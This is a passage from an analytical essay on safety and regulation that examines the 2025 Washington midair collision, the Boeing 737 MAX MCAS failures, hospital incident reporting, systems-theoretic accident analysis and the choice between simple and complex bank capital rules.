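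Perrow's complaint about hindsight is a reason to be cautious with these numbers. Many of the 15,214 events probably involved pilots who could see each other and were keeping apart as the rules allowed. The Board also acknowledges that there was no standard definition of "too close", which made it difficult to compare airports. An analyst in 2023 could not readily have told whether 390 events a month was unusual.

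The hindsight defence is much weaker for the controllers' proposals because, as with Dunn's memo, people with direct responsibility for the subject had asked for a specific change to prevent a specific event. In May 2013 a military helicopter and a regional jet nearly collided in the same area. Controllers formed a working group and proposed moving or eliminating that part of Route 4. They repeated the advice in later years, and members recalled that senior FAA managers gave no explanation for the lack of action. They also asked the FAA to mark collision "hotspots" on the helicopter chart, but the agency refused, saying that hotspots are for ground movements.

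The FAA's routine checks did no better. Its rules required an annual review of helicopter routes, but it could not produce records of any such review for Washington. Its automated system generated 874 reports of potentially risky events around the airport between June 2022 and May 2025, and reviewers classified none of them as a near collision. The reviewers were mostly checking whether anyone had broken a rule, so they were likely to miss the main problem, which was that a helicopter could legally pass dangerously close to a jet. The shared data pool also had access to the automated system's measurements, but nobody there was actively monitoring them.

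Many of the people who could have changed their behaviour did not know they needed to. Helicopter operators were largely unaware that they had been setting off alarms in airliners, and one changed its procedures when it found out. Three Army pilots told investigators they had assumed that the published altitudes kept them clear of aeroplanes, but the FAA had never intended the altitudes to do that. Two of the four pilots interviewed at the jet's airline knew nothing about the helicopter routes.

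The Army did not collect flight data from its helicopters, so it did not know how often they flew too high. Until shortly before the accident, the brigade had one full-time safety manager for five battalions, and he could spend only about half his time on flight safety. Pilots said they were comfortable raising concerns, but they filed no hazard reports in the year before the collision.

The Board did not learn why. It cites research on other pilots, who commonly say that filing takes effort, that they fear the consequences and that they believe nothing will change. A shortage of reports was not the problem among tower controllers, who filed 520 confidential reports between 2011 and 2023.

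### How a warning becomes normal

The Board explained part of this history as the normalisation of deviance, the gradual acceptance of a warning sign as normal because no disaster has followed it. The American sociologist Diane Vaughan gave the process this name in her study of the 1986 loss of the space shuttle Challenger.

In Challenger's case the sign was damage to the O-rings in the booster rockets. Hot gas was not supposed to reach them, but on some early flights it did. Engineers investigated, concluded that the damage was within a safe margin and approved the next flight. That shuttle's return seemed to confirm their judgement, and they later accepted worse damage in the same way. On the evening before Challenger's last launch, engineers at the booster manufacturer argued that the cold would make the O-rings less reliable. They could not prove it with their data, and managers decided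 to launch.

Vaughan's most important finding is that the people involved mostly followed NASA's procedures for accepting risk, so better discipline would not have been enough to save the crew.

In Washington, the warning sign people had come to accept was a helicopter flying close to an airliner, with only a pilot's eyesight keeping them apart. The tower's operations manager testified that controllers would "just make it work", and that this had become normal. One Army instructor admitted that he sometimes reported distant traffic in sight before he had seen it. The Board thinks the instructor in the accident had probably developed the same habit. Such reports plainly broke the rules, unlike what Vaughan found at NASA. But after thousands of safe flights, both controllers and pilots had concluded that the arrangement worked.

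Safe flights are weaker evidence than they seem. If collisions happen at random at a rate of *r* a year, the chance of having none in *T* years is

*e*^(−*rT*)

If collisions happen at an average rate of *r* a year, the probability of seeing none in *T* years falls to 5 per cent only when *rT* is about 3. It takes about three years without a collision to rule out a true rate of one a year with 95 per cent confidence, and about thirty years to rule out one a decade. Near misses happen much more often, so they can reveal a change in risk long before collisions do, but only if people treat them as evidence of danger. A controller who has watched a hundred close passes end safely can easily take them as evidence that the safeguards work.

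In 2023 the tower also stopped requiring supervisors to log when and why they combined the helicopter position with the main one. This simplified the paperwork but made the risk harder to see, because supervisors had one less occasion to think about the decision and managers had no record of how often they did so.

### After the collision

The NTSB's *Midair Collision PSA Airlines Bombardier CRJ700 Airplane and Sikorsky UH-60 Military Helicopter* begins its probable cause with the FAA's decision to put a helicopter route so close to a runway approach. It then says that the FAA failed to review its routes and data and to act on recommendations, and that the air traffic system relied too heavily on visual separation. The Board also blamed the tower team's workload and found that the helicopter crew failed to keep clear and that the Army failed to tell pilots about altimeter error.

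The most immediate remedy was decoupling. In March 2025 the FAA removed the dangerous section of Route 4 from its charts and restricted the use of runway 33 when certain helicopters were nearby. Controllers are also no longer allowed to rely only on pilots to see and avoid each other, according to WVTF's *Families of the 67 who died in last year's midair collision* (2026). These measures would have helped on the night of the accident even if the radio messages had gone wrong in the same way. They reduce capacity somewhat, and police and medical helicopters still need to fly through the area.

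Many of the Board's 50 recommendations would instead make traffic more visible. One is to require aircraft in busy airspace to carry ADS-B In, equipment that receives the positions other aircraft broadcast and displays them in the cockpit. In a simulation, it would have warned the jet's crew 59 seconds before the collision, rather than about 20. The Board had recommended wider use of this technology before. In November 2024, the FAA replied to a recommendation about air tours and similar flights by saying its existing requirements were adequate.

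The FAA can still refuse the Board's recommendations. WVTF reported that by September 2026 the Board was dissatisfied with the FAA's response to a third of the 33 recommendations it had received. Congress can overrule the agency, and on 17 November, almost two years after the collision, House and Senate committee leaders agreed in principle to require the cockpit displays. The agreement is not law, and according to AVweb's *Lawmakers Reach Deal on ADS-B In Mandate*, the leaders had not yet settled the rules for military aircraft.

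Decoupling can also be temporary. The FAA suspended Army training flights near the airport in May 2025, after a Black Hawk came too close and two airliners had to abort their landings. In late November 2026, CBS News' *Army wants to resume training flights near location of deadly Washington, D.C* reported that the Army planned to restart them, possibly within days, although the FAA said it had received no formal request and would have to approve one. The month before, the Army's own investigators had found systemic breakdowns behind the collision, according to ABC News' *Army finds systemic failures behind DC midair collision* (2026).

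### Hospitals copy the airlines

In 1999 the US Institute of Medicine estimated that medical errors killed between 44,000 and 98,000 hospital patients a year, and it recommended reporting systems like those in aviation. US veterans' hospitals hired NASA to run one. England and Wales set up a national system in 2003 that eventually received around two million reports a year, far more than the airlines ever had.

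The results for patients were disappointing. Christopher Landrigan and colleagues reviewed the records of 2,341 admissions to ten hospitals in North Carolina, a state that had worked unusually hard on patient safety. They found about 25 harms for every 100 admissions and no significant fall between 2002 and 2007. The study doesn't isolate the effect of reporting, and harm might have risen without it, but a large benefit should have been visible.

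One explanation is that the reports missed most of the harm. In 2012 the inspector general of the US health department found that hospital reporting systems had captured only about 14 per cent of the harmful events that reviewers identified among Medicare patients. Staff often had not thought of the rest as events to report. A patient's infection may look like bad luck, so it is harder to recognise as a sign that something went wrong than a plane nearly hitting a mountain.

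Carl Macrae, a British researcher who has studied both industries, offers another explanation. He argues that hospitals copied the collection of reports but neglected the work of investigating them and changing practice. Managers treated the number of reports as a measure of safety, although a rise can mean either that care has become more dangerous or that staff are reporting more honestly. Many reports also went to the reporter's own employer, without a neutral body like NASA to protect the sender. Hospitals also differ from one another far more than two aircraft of the same model do, so a lesson from one ward may not transfer easily to another.

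These explanations are reasonable, but the Washington collision complicates the comparison with hospitals. Aviation had neutral organizations collecting reports, protection for the people who filed them, and automatic measurements that did not depend on anyone's honesty, yet it still failed to move a helicopter route. Hospitals might copy the airlines' reporting faithfully and still fail to act on the hazards it reveals.

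### When reports led to change

Reports did the most good when they quickly reached someone who could change the dangerous practice. United could warn its own pilots about the chart at Dulles, and the helicopter operator near Washington could rewrite its own procedures, both without needing another agency's permission. But at the jet's airline, reviews of collision alarms often came months after the event, when it could be hard to identify the other aircraft. The Board has asked the FAA to notify everyone involved in a near miss while the data still exist.

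Moving Route 4 was a different kind of problem because the people who saw the danger did not control the route. The controllers' group was informal, and the managers above it did not have to explain why they rejected its proposal. The Board's recommendations are not binding, but they have more force because the FAA has to answer them and the Board publicly grades the answers. It would take little effort to give front-line staff a similar right to an answer when a group of them proposes a specific safety change. Managers could still refuse, for example because moving a route would endanger someone else, but they would have to give the reason under their own names.

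The Board has also proposed a public database of close encounters, with an agreed definition of how close is too close. This would let airlines, the Army, journalists and passengers see data that had been available to the FAA's own analysts. Some operators and people who file reports may fear the attention, so personal accounts would have to keep the protections that made airlines willing to share. Radar measurements need less protection because they don't depend on anyone admitting a mistake. A database would have let airlines compare Washington with other airports before scheduling more flights there, and it would have given the controllers evidence to take outside the agency, though it would not have forced the FAA to move Route 4.

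## The Boeing 737 MAX: a simpler manual and a hidden control system

Pilots of the Boeing 737 MAX could not look up the software that brought down two of their aircraft, because Boeing had taken it out of the manual, whereas helicopter pilots near Washington could find Route 4 on a published chart. Lion Air flight 610 crashed on 29 October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 on 10 March 2019, killing 346 people in total. Much of what is known about the software's development comes from the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). The committee's Democratic staff wrote it and are harsh on both Boeing and the FAA, but they quote Boeing's emails and test records at length.

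### Why the aircraft had MCAS

In 2011 Airbus was selling a more fuel-efficient version of its A320, and Boeing thought it had no time to design a new aircraft in response. It decided to put larger engines on the 737, which dates from 1967 and sits low to the ground. The previous version's engines already cleared the runway by only 17 inches, so Boeing mounted the new ones further forward and higher up.

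This changed how the aircraft handled at a high angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air). Engine thrust tended to push the nose up further, towards a stall, in which the wings lose lift. In one steep test turn, the control column also became easier to pull, although FAA rules require the force to change smoothly.

Engineers first considered a passive fix, small metal vanes on the wings, but these didn't solve the problem. Boeing then added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, or MCAS. When the angle of attack was too high, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. MCAS was an active control, in the chemical engineers' sense, and depended on a sensor, a computer and a motor.

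In the original design, MCAS worked only at high speed and could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees. In March 2016, a year before the FAA certified the aircraft, test pilots found that the plane also handled badly near a stall at lower speeds. Boeing extended MCAS to those speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees, more than four times the original. It had already analysed the effects of single and multiple failures, and it did not repeat the analysis after these changes.

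Boeing had previously built a more cautious version of MCAS for an Air Force refuelling tanker:

| | Tanker | 737 MAX before the crashes |
|---|---|---|
| Angle-of-attack sensors used | At least two | One at a time, although the aircraft had two |
| Movements of the stabiliser | One per activation | Repeated |
| Power to push the nose down | Limited | Up to 2.5 degrees each time |
| How pilots could stop it | Pull back on the column | Recognise a runaway stabiliser and follow the procedure for it |

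### Why one sensor seemed enough

Boeing judged that an unwanted MCAS activation was not dangerous enough to require a second sensor, because it expected pilots to handle it. Pilots already trained for a stabiliser that moves on its own, and they could stop it by cutting power to the motor. The FAA assumed in its guidance that pilots would recognise the problem and act within four seconds.

The committee quotes the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), which found no studies to support the guidance on pilots' reaction times. Experts from the FAA, NASA and nine other regulators took part in the review. They did not have to agree on its findings (Claims Journal, *Safety Panel Says FAA Failed To Properly Review 737 Max Jet Anti-Stall*, 2019), so some findings may represent a minority view.

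Boeing had evidence against the four-second assumption. In 2012 two of its test pilots faced a runaway stabiliser in a simulator. One reacted in about four seconds, but the other took more than ten and found the result "catastrophic". An engineer asked whether Boeing should design the system for pilots who would not recognise the problem in time. The finding appeared in six internal documents between 2015 and 2018, but the committee found no sign that Boeing had sent it to the FAA. Two pilots are too few to estimate how often crews would fail, but one failure was a good reason to test more pilots.

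In December 2015 another engineer asked whether a single faulty sensor could cause MCAS to respond incorrectly. In June 2016, MCAS kept undoing a test pilot's attempts to adjust the stabiliser, and that engineer asked for a further investigation. Someone asked what would happen if the sensor data were faulty, and a colleague wrongly replied that MCAS would shut down immediately. Another wrote that a pilot "could fight the MCAS input and over time find themselves in a large mistrim", but did not think this was a safety problem. Two days later, participants in a meeting decided that no redesign was necessary.

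Dunn's warning at Babcock and Wilcox stalled between departments, whereas the Boeing engineers' questions reached the right people, who answered them incorrectly. A better channel for warnings would not have been enough at Boeing. Someone also needed to check the answers, and checking the one about the faulty sensor would only have required feeding a false reading into a simulator.

### What Boeing left out

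Boeing wanted pilots of the previous 737 to be able to switch to the MAX without simulator training. In 2013 employees noted that emphasising that MCAS was new might have a "greater certification and training impact". They agreed to describe it outside the company as an addition to speed trim, an existing system. Someone complained in Boeing's database that every new "buzzword" meant costs for changing manuals and training.

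On 30 March 2016 the programme's leaders approved the more powerful MCAS. About three hours later Mark Forkner, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737, asked the FAA for permission to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. He called it "completely transparent to the flight crew", meaning they would not notice it. The FAA official who agreed did not know about the redesign, and the committee could not establish whether Forkner did.

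Boeing's chief executive later said that the company did not want to give pilots more information than was useful. That principle is sensible, because emergency procedures would be hard to find in a manual that described every line of software, but a system that can repeatedly push the nose down against the pilot's wishes is surely useful to know about. The 2013 records also show that cost was a reason for playing it down. Boeing says that it told the FAA about MCAS many times, including its wider range, and it had described the early version to Southwest Airlines in 2014.

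Removing MCAS from the manual gave pilots a simpler description of the aircraft and simplified their training, but every connection in the aircraft stayed the same. The wish for common training had also encouraged Boeing to add the software. According to FlightGlobal, Boeing said MCAS was there to make the MAX feel like the earlier 737. Using one group of pilots for both models simplified airlines' operations, but the software made the aircraft more complicated.

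A software mistake deprived many pilots of another source of information. Boeing meant every MAX to have an alert that came on when the two angle-of-attack sensors gave different readings. The alert did not work on more than 80 per cent of the fleet, because the software enabled it only on aircraft with an optional display. Boeing identified the fault in August 2017 and put off the repair until 2020. It prepared a notice for airlines but never sent it.

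### Two Lion Air flights with the same fault

The Lion Air aircraft had been in service for about two months when its speed and altitude displays began having problems. On 28 October 2018, according to Aviation Safety Network, engineers in Denpasar, Bali, replaced an angle-of-attack sensor. The replacement read too high. On the next flight, to Jakarta, MCAS pushed the nose down, but the crew used the runaway stabiliser procedure and landed safely.

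The crew did not record in the maintenance log that they had used that procedure, or that the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, had run continuously. The next crew therefore had no written warning of the most important symptoms. Indonesian investigators listed the incomplete log entry among nine contributing factors, along with the reliance on one sensor, according to Cranfield University's *Lion Air Flight 610*.

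On the next morning's flight, the bad sensor set off the stick shaker and corrupted the airspeed and altitude displays. Once the pilots had retracted the flaps, it also triggered MCAS, which activated more than 20 times in about six minutes. The aircraft hit the Java Sea 13 minutes after take-off, killing all 189 people aboard. Boeing had tested how pilots reacted to MCAS, but not with all the other alarms that a faulty sensor would cause. The sensor served several subsystems, and Perrow had named such shared components as a source of complexity.

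### The FAA's estimate

Boeing and the FAA reminded pilots of the runaway stabiliser procedure within nine days, but neither notice mentioned MCAS. Boeing described the system to airlines on 10 November, after they asked for more information.

In December, FAA staff estimated that if the software were left unchanged, a fleet of 4,800 aircraft would have more than 15 fatal crashes over 30 years, killing over 2,900 people. They assumed that 1 pilot in 100 would fail to respond correctly. The FAA still let the aircraft fly while Boeing prepared new software, which the agency expected by July 2019.

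A rough calculation shows why the wait could have seemed tolerable. Fifteen crashes in 4,800 × 30 aircraft-years is one in every 9,600. If 400 aircraft flew for the seven months until July, they would accumulate about 233 aircraft-years, so the expected number of crashes would be 233 ÷ 9,600, or 0.024. The result depends heavily on how many pilots fail:

| Share of pilots who fail to respond correctly | Expected crashes before the repair | Chance of at least one |
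|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.024 | 2% |
| 1 in 10 | 0.24 | 22% |
| 1 in 2 | 1.2 | 70% |

These figures are probably too low, because the fleet would take years to reach 4,800 aircraft, so the same 15 crashes would come from fewer aircraft-years. Even the first row implies about a 1 in 40 chance of losing an airliner within months, for a reason the FAA already understood. The agency had chosen 1 in 100 apparently without knowing that one of Boeing's two test pilots had been too slow. Boeing had withheld that result, so the FAA lacked evidence against the most important number in its estimate.

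The estimate went to a review board in Seattle, but Ali Bahrami, the FAA's head of aviation safety, later said he was not familiar with its details. In February 2019 he and his colleagues described the Lion Air crash to congressional leaders as a "one-off". He defended the decision to let the MAX keep flying by saying that pilots were part of the system and the FAA relied on them to do certain things. Boeing delivered nearly 150 more aircraft between the crashes, bringing the fleet to 387.

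On 10 March another faulty reading triggered MCAS on the Ethiopian Airlines flight. The crew cut power to the stabiliser motor, but the aircraft was flying so fast that they could not turn the manual stabiliser wheel. They restored power, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. The aircraft crashed six minutes after take-off, killing all 157 people aboard. The FAA grounded the MAX three days later, after every other aviation authority.

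The crew who landed safely in October had no description of MCAS, while the Ethiopian crew crashed four months after Boeing had sent one to airlines. Three flights are too few to show how much a better manual would have improved the odds, but they suggest that making MCAS less powerful would have protected flights better than informing pilots about it did.

### Safety as a control problem

Nancy Leveson, an MIT engineer who had criticised both Perrow and the high reliability researchers, offers a different way to analyse such accidents. She writes in *Safety-III* that accidents result from inadequate control of hazards, and that there is "no such thing as a root cause". Her model is STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes).

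In STAMP, a controller (a person, computer or organisation) sends control actions to a process and receives feedback about it. The controller chooses its actions using a process model, which is its representation of the process's current state. If that model is wrong, the controller can follow its rules perfectly and still cause an accident. At least three controllers had a wrong model of the MAX.

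| Controller | Control action | Feedback | Mistaken process model |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCAS | Move the stabiliser | One sensor | The aircraft is about to stall |
| Pilots | Use the column, the trim switches or the cutout switches | Column forces, displays and many alarms | No automatic system will keep pushing the nose down |
| FAA | Approve, restrict or ground the aircraft | Boeing's documents and test flights | MCAS is a minor addition that rarely acts |

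The FAA misunderstood MCAS partly because Boeing had not updated some certification documents after extending the system to lower speeds. The agency had also delegated 79 of the 91 certification plans to Boeing, so much of its feedback came from employees of the company it was overseeing.

Engineers can use the same approach before an accident through System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which researchers have since applied to AI. They decide which losses to prevent, draw the control loops and ask how each control action could be unsafe. A control action can be unsafe in four ways, and MCAS illustrates all of them.

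| Unsafe control action | In MCAS | A design rule that follows |
|---|---|---|
| The controller does not act when it should | MCAS does not lower the nose as the aircraft approaches a stall | Tell the pilots when MCAS is unavailable |
| It acts when it should not | MCAS lowers the nose because a sensor reads too high | Check the reading against another source |
| It acts too early, too late or in the wrong order | MCAS acts again just after the pilot has corrected its last movement | Do not repeat the action for the same reading |
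| It stops too soon or continues too long | MCAS moves the stabiliser so far that the column cannot compensate | Keep the total movement within what the pilot can overcome |

In 2012 Boeing considered a cockpit light that would come on if MCAS failed to activate, the possibility in the first row. The crashes came from the possibilities in the other three rows. A team that had to fill in every row would have found it harder to treat repeated activation as a side issue.

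However, the table is easy to complete after two crashes. Boeing's engineers had asked most of these questions without STPA, and their colleagues had answered that pilots would cope. A team using STPA could have written the same answer in the table. A good test of STPA would be to give separate teams the designs of several aircraft systems, some with known faults, and compare how many faults they found with STPA and with older methods. The teams would also have to estimate how serious each fault was, since Boeing got that estimate wrong.

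STAMP makes the choice between the two remedies more precise. Limiting what MCAS could do would have made its control action safer regardless of what the pilots knew. Describing MCAS in the manual would have corrected the pilots' process model, but that would have helped only if they had time to use it.

### Was it a reasonable mistake?

John Downer doubts that people can learn much from normal accidents, but he thinks they can learn from another kind, which he calls epistemic accidents. In these, a technology fails because engineers had good reason to believe something that was wrong. His example is the older 737 that lost a large part of its cabin roof over Hawaii in 1988 while flying for Aloha Airlines. Engineers had believed that the fuselage would contain any tear, and their tests supported this belief, but many small cracks joined up.

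Downer argues that tests never reproduce the real world exactly, so some well-supported beliefs will turn out to be false however careful engineers are. He expects accidents caused by these false beliefs to be more common in novel designs. Unlike normal accidents, they are also likely to recur, because every copy of the design depends on the same mistaken belief.

The MAX fits part of this description. The same design fault destroyed two aircraft in under five months. The international panel found that MCAS used a control surface in a way "the regulations never accounted for" (FlightGlobal). After the first crash, Boeing and the FAA both concluded that nobody had broken the certification rules. Another panel judged the FAA's certification system "effective" overall and saw no value in treating updated designs such as the MAX as completely new (Claims Journal, 2020).

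But following the rules does not make a belief reasonable. Boeing could reasonably have relied on the FAA's four-second guidance until the 2012 simulator test, which gave it evidence that a trained test pilot might take too long to respond. The belief that MCAS would shut down when a sensor failed was a mistake about Boeing's own design. The Lion Air crash is therefore a poor example of an epistemic accident, and the Ethiopian crash is an even poorer one, because by then the FAA had identified the fault and estimated how many people it might kill.

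Perrow's category doesn't fit well either. One bad sensor started each sequence, and Boeing's engineers had raised the possibility of both a sensor failure and repeated activation. The crashes were closer to component failure accidents, although the many simultaneous alarms confused the crews in the way Perrow described.

### The repairs

The FAA allowed the MAX to fly again in November 2020. According to the FAA's *Boeing 737 MAX Reading Room*, the agency required four design changes, including new flight-control software and a working alert for when the sensors disagree. The main repairs used both remedies as well as redundancy.

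| Repair | Type | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| MCAS acts only once for each high reading | Simpler | Removes the repeated contest with the pilot |
| Pilots can always overcome MCAS with the column | More loosely coupled | Gives them time to work out what is wrong |
| MCAS compares both sensors and stays off if they disagree | More redundant | Stops one bad sensor from triggering it |
| The disagreement alert works on every aircraft | More transparent to pilots | Shows them that a sensor may be faulty |
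| Manuals and simulator training cover MCAS | More transparent to pilots | Corrects their picture of the aircraft |

The first two would have helped on both fatal flights even if the sensor had failed and nobody had told the pilots about MCAS. Comparing the sensors would probably have prevented the activations. This works well against damage or a bad repair on one side of the aircraft, but less well against problems that affect both sensors, such as ice or a shared calibration error.

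With two sensors, the new software can detect that one is wrong but not which one, so it switches MCAS off and the pilots finish the flight without it. This is acceptable only if they can fly the aircraft safely that way, which raises the question of whether the MAX needed MCAS at all. Removing it would have been the simplest repair, but Boeing would then have needed another way to meet the rules on control forces and stalls, and the metal vanes had already failed to do so.

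## Bank capital rules: tests of simple against complex regulation

In 2012 two Bank of England economists argued that much simpler rules would make banks safer. Their proposal mainly simplifies the rules, because replacing thousands of pages with one simple ratio would leave banks with the same loans, trades and debts to each other. Boeing similarly shortened the MAX's manual but left the aircraft as complicated as before, whereas Kletz simplified chemical plants themselves by removing hazards. The banking proposal is unusually easy to test because banks publish accounts and dozens of large ones failed in the same crisis.

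### Two ways to measure a bank's cushion

A bank's capital is the funding it does not have to repay, mostly its shareholders' investment and past profits. When loans go bad, capital absorbs the losses first. If the losses exceed the bank's capital, it can no longer repay its depositors and lenders in full.

The leverage ratio is a bank's capital divided by its total assets. The risk-weighted ratio divides capital by a total in which riskier assets count for more. To get that total, the bank multiplies the value of each asset by a weight and adds up the results. The table compares two invented banks using weights from Basel I, the first international agreement on bank capital.

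| | Weight | Bank A | Bank B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government bonds | 0% | $50bn | $10bn |
| Mortgages | 50% | $40bn | $20bn |
| Company loans | 100% | $10bn | $70bn |
| Risk-weighted assets | | $30bn | $80bn |
| Capital | | $3bn | $6bn |
| **Leverage ratio** | | 3% | 6% |
| **Risk-weighted ratio** | | 10% | 7.5% |

Basel I required a risk-weighted ratio of at least 8 per cent, so Bank A passes and Bank B fails, although B has twice as much capital for the same total assets. Which bank is safer depends on which assets lose value. If mortgages lose 8 per cent of their value, A loses $3.2 billion and is insolvent, while B loses $1.6 billion and survives. If company loans lose 9 per cent, B loses $6.3 billion and fails, while A loses only $0.9 billion. The risk-weighted ratio is the better guide to safety if regulators know beforehand which assets are dangerous.

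### Why a cruder rule might predict better

A dog catches a frisbee by running so that its angle of gaze stays roughly constant, without solving any equations. In *The dog and the frisbee*, Haldane and Madouros (2012) argue that regulators should also prefer simple rules when the world is hard to predict, but they describe rules that have become more complex.

| Agreement | Pages | How large banks measured the risk of loans |
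|---|---|---|
| Basel I (1988) | 30 | A handful of fixed weights, which they could apply with pen and paper |
| Basel II (2004) | 347 | They could use their own statistical models |
| Basel III (2010) | 616 | They could still use models, but with a simple leverage ratio as a backstop |

Page counts are a crude measure, partly because Basel III also covers other subjects. The number of calculations, a better measure, rose from single figures to several million for a large bank. Many of these calculations are based on 20 to 30 years of loan data or less than five years of market data.

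Models with many parameters can mistake noise for a pattern. Statisticians divide a model's expected error into three parts:

prediction error = bias² + variance + noise

Bias is the error from leaving out real structure. Variance is the error from fitting chance patterns in one sample, so that another sample would have produced a different model. Noise is the error no model can remove. Simple models usually have more bias and complex ones more variance, though variance shrinks as data accumulate.

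In one example, researchers tried to recover a cubic curve, based on London's daily temperatures in 2000, from 30 noisy readings. A quadratic is too simple to match the curve exactly, but its average error was smaller than that of a degree-10 polynomial, which could match the curve exactly but also fitted the noise. A straight line also did badly, so the simplest model is not always best.

Haldane and Madouros ran a similar experiment with artificial share prices. With less than about two years of data, a simpler formula forecast volatility better than the formula that had generated the prices. The true formula needed about 400 years of data to outperform the simpler one. Real markets are harder to forecast because they change, and data from before a change can mislead.

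The speech cites Perrow in support, but Perrow denied that the 2008 crisis was a normal accident. He thought many financiers had known the risks and taken them anyway. If he was right, a simple ratio has another advantage because banks have fewer ways to manipulate it, a point Haldane and Madouros also make.

### The evidence from 2008

Haldane and Madouros examined about 100 banks that each had more than $100 billion in assets at the end of 2006. During the crisis, 37 of them failed, meaning they collapsed or needed a government rescue. The failed banks' risk-weighted capital ratios were not significantly different from those of the survivors, but the failed banks' leverage ratios were 1.2 percentage points lower on average, a difference significant at the 1 per cent level.

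The result reversed for some 8,500 mostly small American banks, 442 of which failed. The risk-weighted ratio predicted failure among these banks, but the leverage ratio was not a significant predictor. Haldane and Madouros suggest that the leverage ratio American banks already had to meet may have pushed them towards riskier assets, which only the risk-weighted ratio could detect, or that risk weights may work better for banks with simpler businesses.

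To explore the second explanation, they built a model that predicted failures among the small banks from five standard indicators, including capital, earnings and liquidity. When they fitted it to only 100 banks, it predicted worse than any single indicator, and worse than assuming the same risk for every bank. With 1,000 banks, it did better than that assumption but still worse than liquidity alone. This supports their general point about small samples. However, a regulator in 2006 would not have known to choose liquidity.

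The test on large banks also has a serious limitation. Aikman, Galesic and colleagues (2014) point out in *Taking uncertainty seriously* that banks still reported their 2005 and 2006 ratios on the Basel I basis. The "complex" measure that performed worse than the leverage ratio was therefore mostly the 30-page Basel I rule. The result is evidence against the Basel I risk weights, but it provides little evidence about the models with millions of parameters that Haldane and Madouros criticised.

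All the failures also came from one crisis, which began with mortgages and securities that regulators had treated as fairly safe. Bank A fails in this kind of crisis in the worked example. A wave of company bankruptcies might have made the risk weights look much better. Still, crises may tend to start in supposedly safe assets, because low weights let banks buy a lot of them with little capital.

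### A simulation and a decision tree

Aikman and colleagues, a team from the Bank of England and the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, tested a version of the complex rule, but only in a simulation. They took default rates on company bonds from 1920 to 2011, drew ten-year blocks at random and joined them into long artificial histories. For each year, they compared a bank's losses with the capital that three rules would have required. The model-based rule estimated the chance of default from the previous five years, the shortest period Basel II allowed. Its designers intended losses to exceed capital only once in 1,000 years.

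| Rule | Years in which losses exceeded capital: whole portfolio | B-rated loans | Riskiest loans (CCC to C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basel I, one weight for all company loans | 0% | 1.2% | 30% |
| Basel II standardised, fixed weights by credit rating | 0% | 0% | 18.7% |
| Basel II, bank's own model | 1% | 1.9% | 6.4% |

On the whole portfolio, the model failed ten times as often as intended. After a few calm years, the last wave of defaults dropped out of the data and the required capital fell, so the bank held too little when the next wave came. The model also required about a third less capital on average than the standardised weights, which would make any rule fail more often. The researchers therefore scaled down the standardised weights until both rules required the same average amount, and the standardised weights still did better. For the riskiest loans, the model did better because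 it required far more capital.

The main test was somewhat unfair to the model. The researchers gave it the minimum amount of data and removed most of a floor that Basel II sets for the estimated chance of default. With roughly 20 years of data, the model came close to its target. A floor of half the historical default rate eliminated the failures on every type of loan except the riskiest. This suggests that regulators can keep a model if they add a crude limit for when it is badly wrong. The simulation also did not include banks gaming the rules.

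The team then compared 11 indicators on 116 large banks in 25 countries, 42 of which had failed by the end of 2009. Simple measures, such as the leverage ratio and the ratio of loans to deposits, often predicted failure better than more elaborate ones. The team also built a "fast-and-frugal tree", a short series of yes-or-no questions in which one answer can be enough to decide. Doctors use such a tree for suspected heart attacks. If the electrocardiogram shows a particular abnormality, the patient goes straight to intensive care. If it does not, and chest pain is not the main symptom, the patient goes to an ordinary ward. Doctors ask a third question only about the remaining patients.

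According to GlobalCapital's *When regulators admit they cannot know*, the four measures for banks were the leverage ratio, a capital ratio based on the bank's stock market value, the amount of short-term funding from financial markets, and loans relative to deposits. The tree ends in a red or green flag. It did about as well as a standard regression that used more information, and a bank's directors could see exactly why the bank had received a red flag. Matching the regression is a good result for such a simple method, but it isn't evidence that the regression was harmful. If regulators published the cut-off points, banks could aim to fall just on the right side of them.

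### Keeping both ratios

The main objection to a leverage ratio is that it requires as much capital for a government bond as for a speculative loan of the same size. Suppose Bank A sells $40 billion of its government bonds and lends the money to companies. Its leverage ratio stays at 3 per cent, while its risk-weighted ratio drops from 10 to 4.3 per cent. If Bank A had to meet only the leverage ratio, it could make this switch without raising capital, and it would earn more interest on the loans than on the bonds.

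In a theoretical model by Acosta-Smith, Grill and Lang (2018, *The leverage ratio, risk taking and bank stability*), banks constrained by a leverage ratio take modestly more risk, but their extra capital more than offsets it, so they are less likely to fail. The paper's estimates from real banks also point to some increase in risk-taking. The model assumes that the leverage ratio supplements a risk-based rule, so it does not support relying on the leverage ratio alone.

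Bankers also complain that deposits at the central bank count in full towards total assets, though they carry almost no risk. American Banker's *Setting the record straight on why leverage ratio must change*, an industry opinion piece, notes that the Bank of England removed such deposits from the calculation for this reason. The exemption is sensible, but each further exemption would make the simple rule more like the complex one.

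Using both ratios closes the most obvious gaps in each. The leverage ratio limits how far a bank can expand by buying assets with low risk weights, and the risk weights make it costly to fill the balance sheet with risky assets. Even Haldane and Madouros suggest putting the two on a more equal footing. By Sagan's reasoning about redundancy, the two checks combine well because they tend to fail for different reasons.

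The two ratios share a weakness because they use the same figure for capital. Silicon Valley Bank met its capital requirements until it failed in March 2023. Rising interest rates had sharply reduced the value of its bonds, but the rules let it exclude those losses from its capital, so neither ratio revealed the problem. Mondaq's *Basel III Endgame Evolution* explains that American regulators have since proposed making large regional banks count some losses of this kind. The change would cover securities a bank might sell, but most of Silicon Valley Bank's losses were on bonds it had said it would hold to maturity.

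### Capital rules in 2026

The Basel Committee, which sets the international standards, finished Basel III in 2017. Trapanese, in *Regulatory complexity, uncertainty and systemic risk*, sees the final version as a step back towards simplicity. The final version restricts banks' use of their own models and prevents those models from reducing risk-weighted assets below 72.5 per cent of what the standard weights would give. The European Union has applied most of it since January 2025, and Britain chose to start in January 2027.

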